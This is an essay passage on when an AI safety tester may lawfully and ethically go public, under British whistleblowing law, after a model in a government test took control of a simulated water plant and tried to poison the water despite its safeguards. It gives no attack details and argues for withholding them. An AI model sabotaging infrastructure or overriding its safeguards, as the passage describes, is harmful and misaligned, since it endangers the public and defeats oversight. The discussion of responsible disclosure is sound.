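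In Britain, a tester who goes to the press must reasonably believe that the claim is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. Usually they must also have told their employer or a listed body first, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence. The law drops this last requirement if the wrong is "exceptionally serious". An attempt to poison a city's water would surely qualify, but a tribunal might hesitate to say the same of an attempt made in a simulation.

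A tester who has decided to accept these risks should disclose only what people need to protect themselves. In this case they could name the model and say that in a government test it took control of a simulated water plant despite its safeguards. They could add that the developer disputes the test, and that utilities should take the relevant controllers offline. They can keep secret the prompts, the flaw and anything about how the company built the model, because nobody needs those details to take the controllers offline.

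The tester should also have tried less drastic routes first, unless there was no time. This strengthens a legal defense, but the more important reason is that the tester may be wrong. The developer might show that the alarms defeat the attack, or CISA might get the equipment repaired before the launch. Disclosure is easier to defend if the developer has seen the repeated test and still plans to ship, officials have received the finding and done nothing, and people could reduce the danger if they knew about it.

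Even then, the strength of the evidence matters. Five successes in 20 attempts on a realistic copy of a plant would justify far greater personal risk than one success on a toy version. If outside researchers could find the same weakness within a day of launch without causing harm, a tester might reasonably wait for them. The case for speaking would be stronger if the developer intended to use the model only internally, with access to real industrial systems, because nobody outside could check it.
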